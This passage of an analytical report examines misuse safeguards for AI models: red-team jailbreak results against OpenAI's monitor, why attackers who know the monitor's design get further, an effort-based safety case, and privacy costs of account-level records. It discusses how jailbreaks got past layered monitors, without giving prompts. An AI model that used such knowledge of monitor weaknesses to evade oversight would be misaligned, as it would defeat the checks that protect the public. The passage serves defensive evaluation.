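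The contestants succeeded on 0.98% of attempts. OpenAI sorted their reports into six groups by technique and examined ten from each. Its monitor would have blocked all 58 real violations among the 60. This is a good result, but the samples are small. Even if the monitor blocks all ten examples of a technique, its true miss rate for that technique could be as high as 26%. The phrase "would have blocked" also suggests that OpenAI ran the monitor on the reports afterwards. If so, the requests had been adapted to defeat the model but not the monitor.

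The institute's testers could adapt their attacks because they had access to the content policy, the monitor's design, the reasoning its models wrote before each decision, and prototypes of the safeguards. They found one jailbreak that passed every layer, which OpenAI was fixing when it published the results. OpenAI points out that an ordinary user would have triggered many flags while developing the jailbreak and eventually been banned. That is probably true of one person with one account, but the argument is weaker for a well-funded group with many accounts, or for anyone who receives the finished technique from somebody else.

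Across the four groups, the testers who knew most about the defences got furthest. A low success rate among people who can't see the monitor is weak evidence that it would resist someone who understands it. Anthropic's tests showed the same pattern, with experts outside the bounty programme finding universal jailbreaks for a cascade that had withstood the programme's participants. Operators should give at least one team the details of the router, ask it to attack the whole pipeline, and let it adapt its attacks after each failure.

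*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, sets out one way to turn test results into a decision about whether to release the system. A hypothetical developer has red-teamers attack the safeguards, estimates from their results how much effort evasion takes, and enters this estimate into a quantitative model of how much the AI system would add to the risk. Effort is a more useful measure than a success rate because it can be compared with the effort real attackers are likely to make. For example, an attack that takes 30 hours would deter a casual user but would hardly slow a government.

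### Privacy, delay and false positives

A blocking check and a silent one harm innocent people in different ways. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the week Fable 5 launched, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. If a silent check had made the same mistake, the user would have received the normal answer with no delay, but the flag might have led a stranger to read the conversation. Grouping flags by account reduces the number of conversations people need to read, but it requires the operator to keep a record of what each account has done.

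Many businesses don't want their AI supplier to keep such a record, and some have agreements under which the supplier deletes conversations immediately. OpenAI still screened each GPT-5 response to these customers for biological and chemical risks. An operator can also review randomly selected requests before deleting them. Without a record, though, it can't recognize a harmful project that someone has divided among many innocent-looking requests, or notice that a stolen account is being used in an unusual way.

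Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes keeping the record in cloud storage that the customer controls. The company worked on the system with more than 100 customers in fields such as banking, healthcare and law. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor with no retention, which presumably left Anthropic less able to detect misuse spread over many of their requests. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta on November 24, 2026. It is a sensible compromise for a large company that wants to know if a thief is using its account. But if the customer is the attacker, the attacker controls the record, which is a problem unless Anthropic can be sure that the record is complete.
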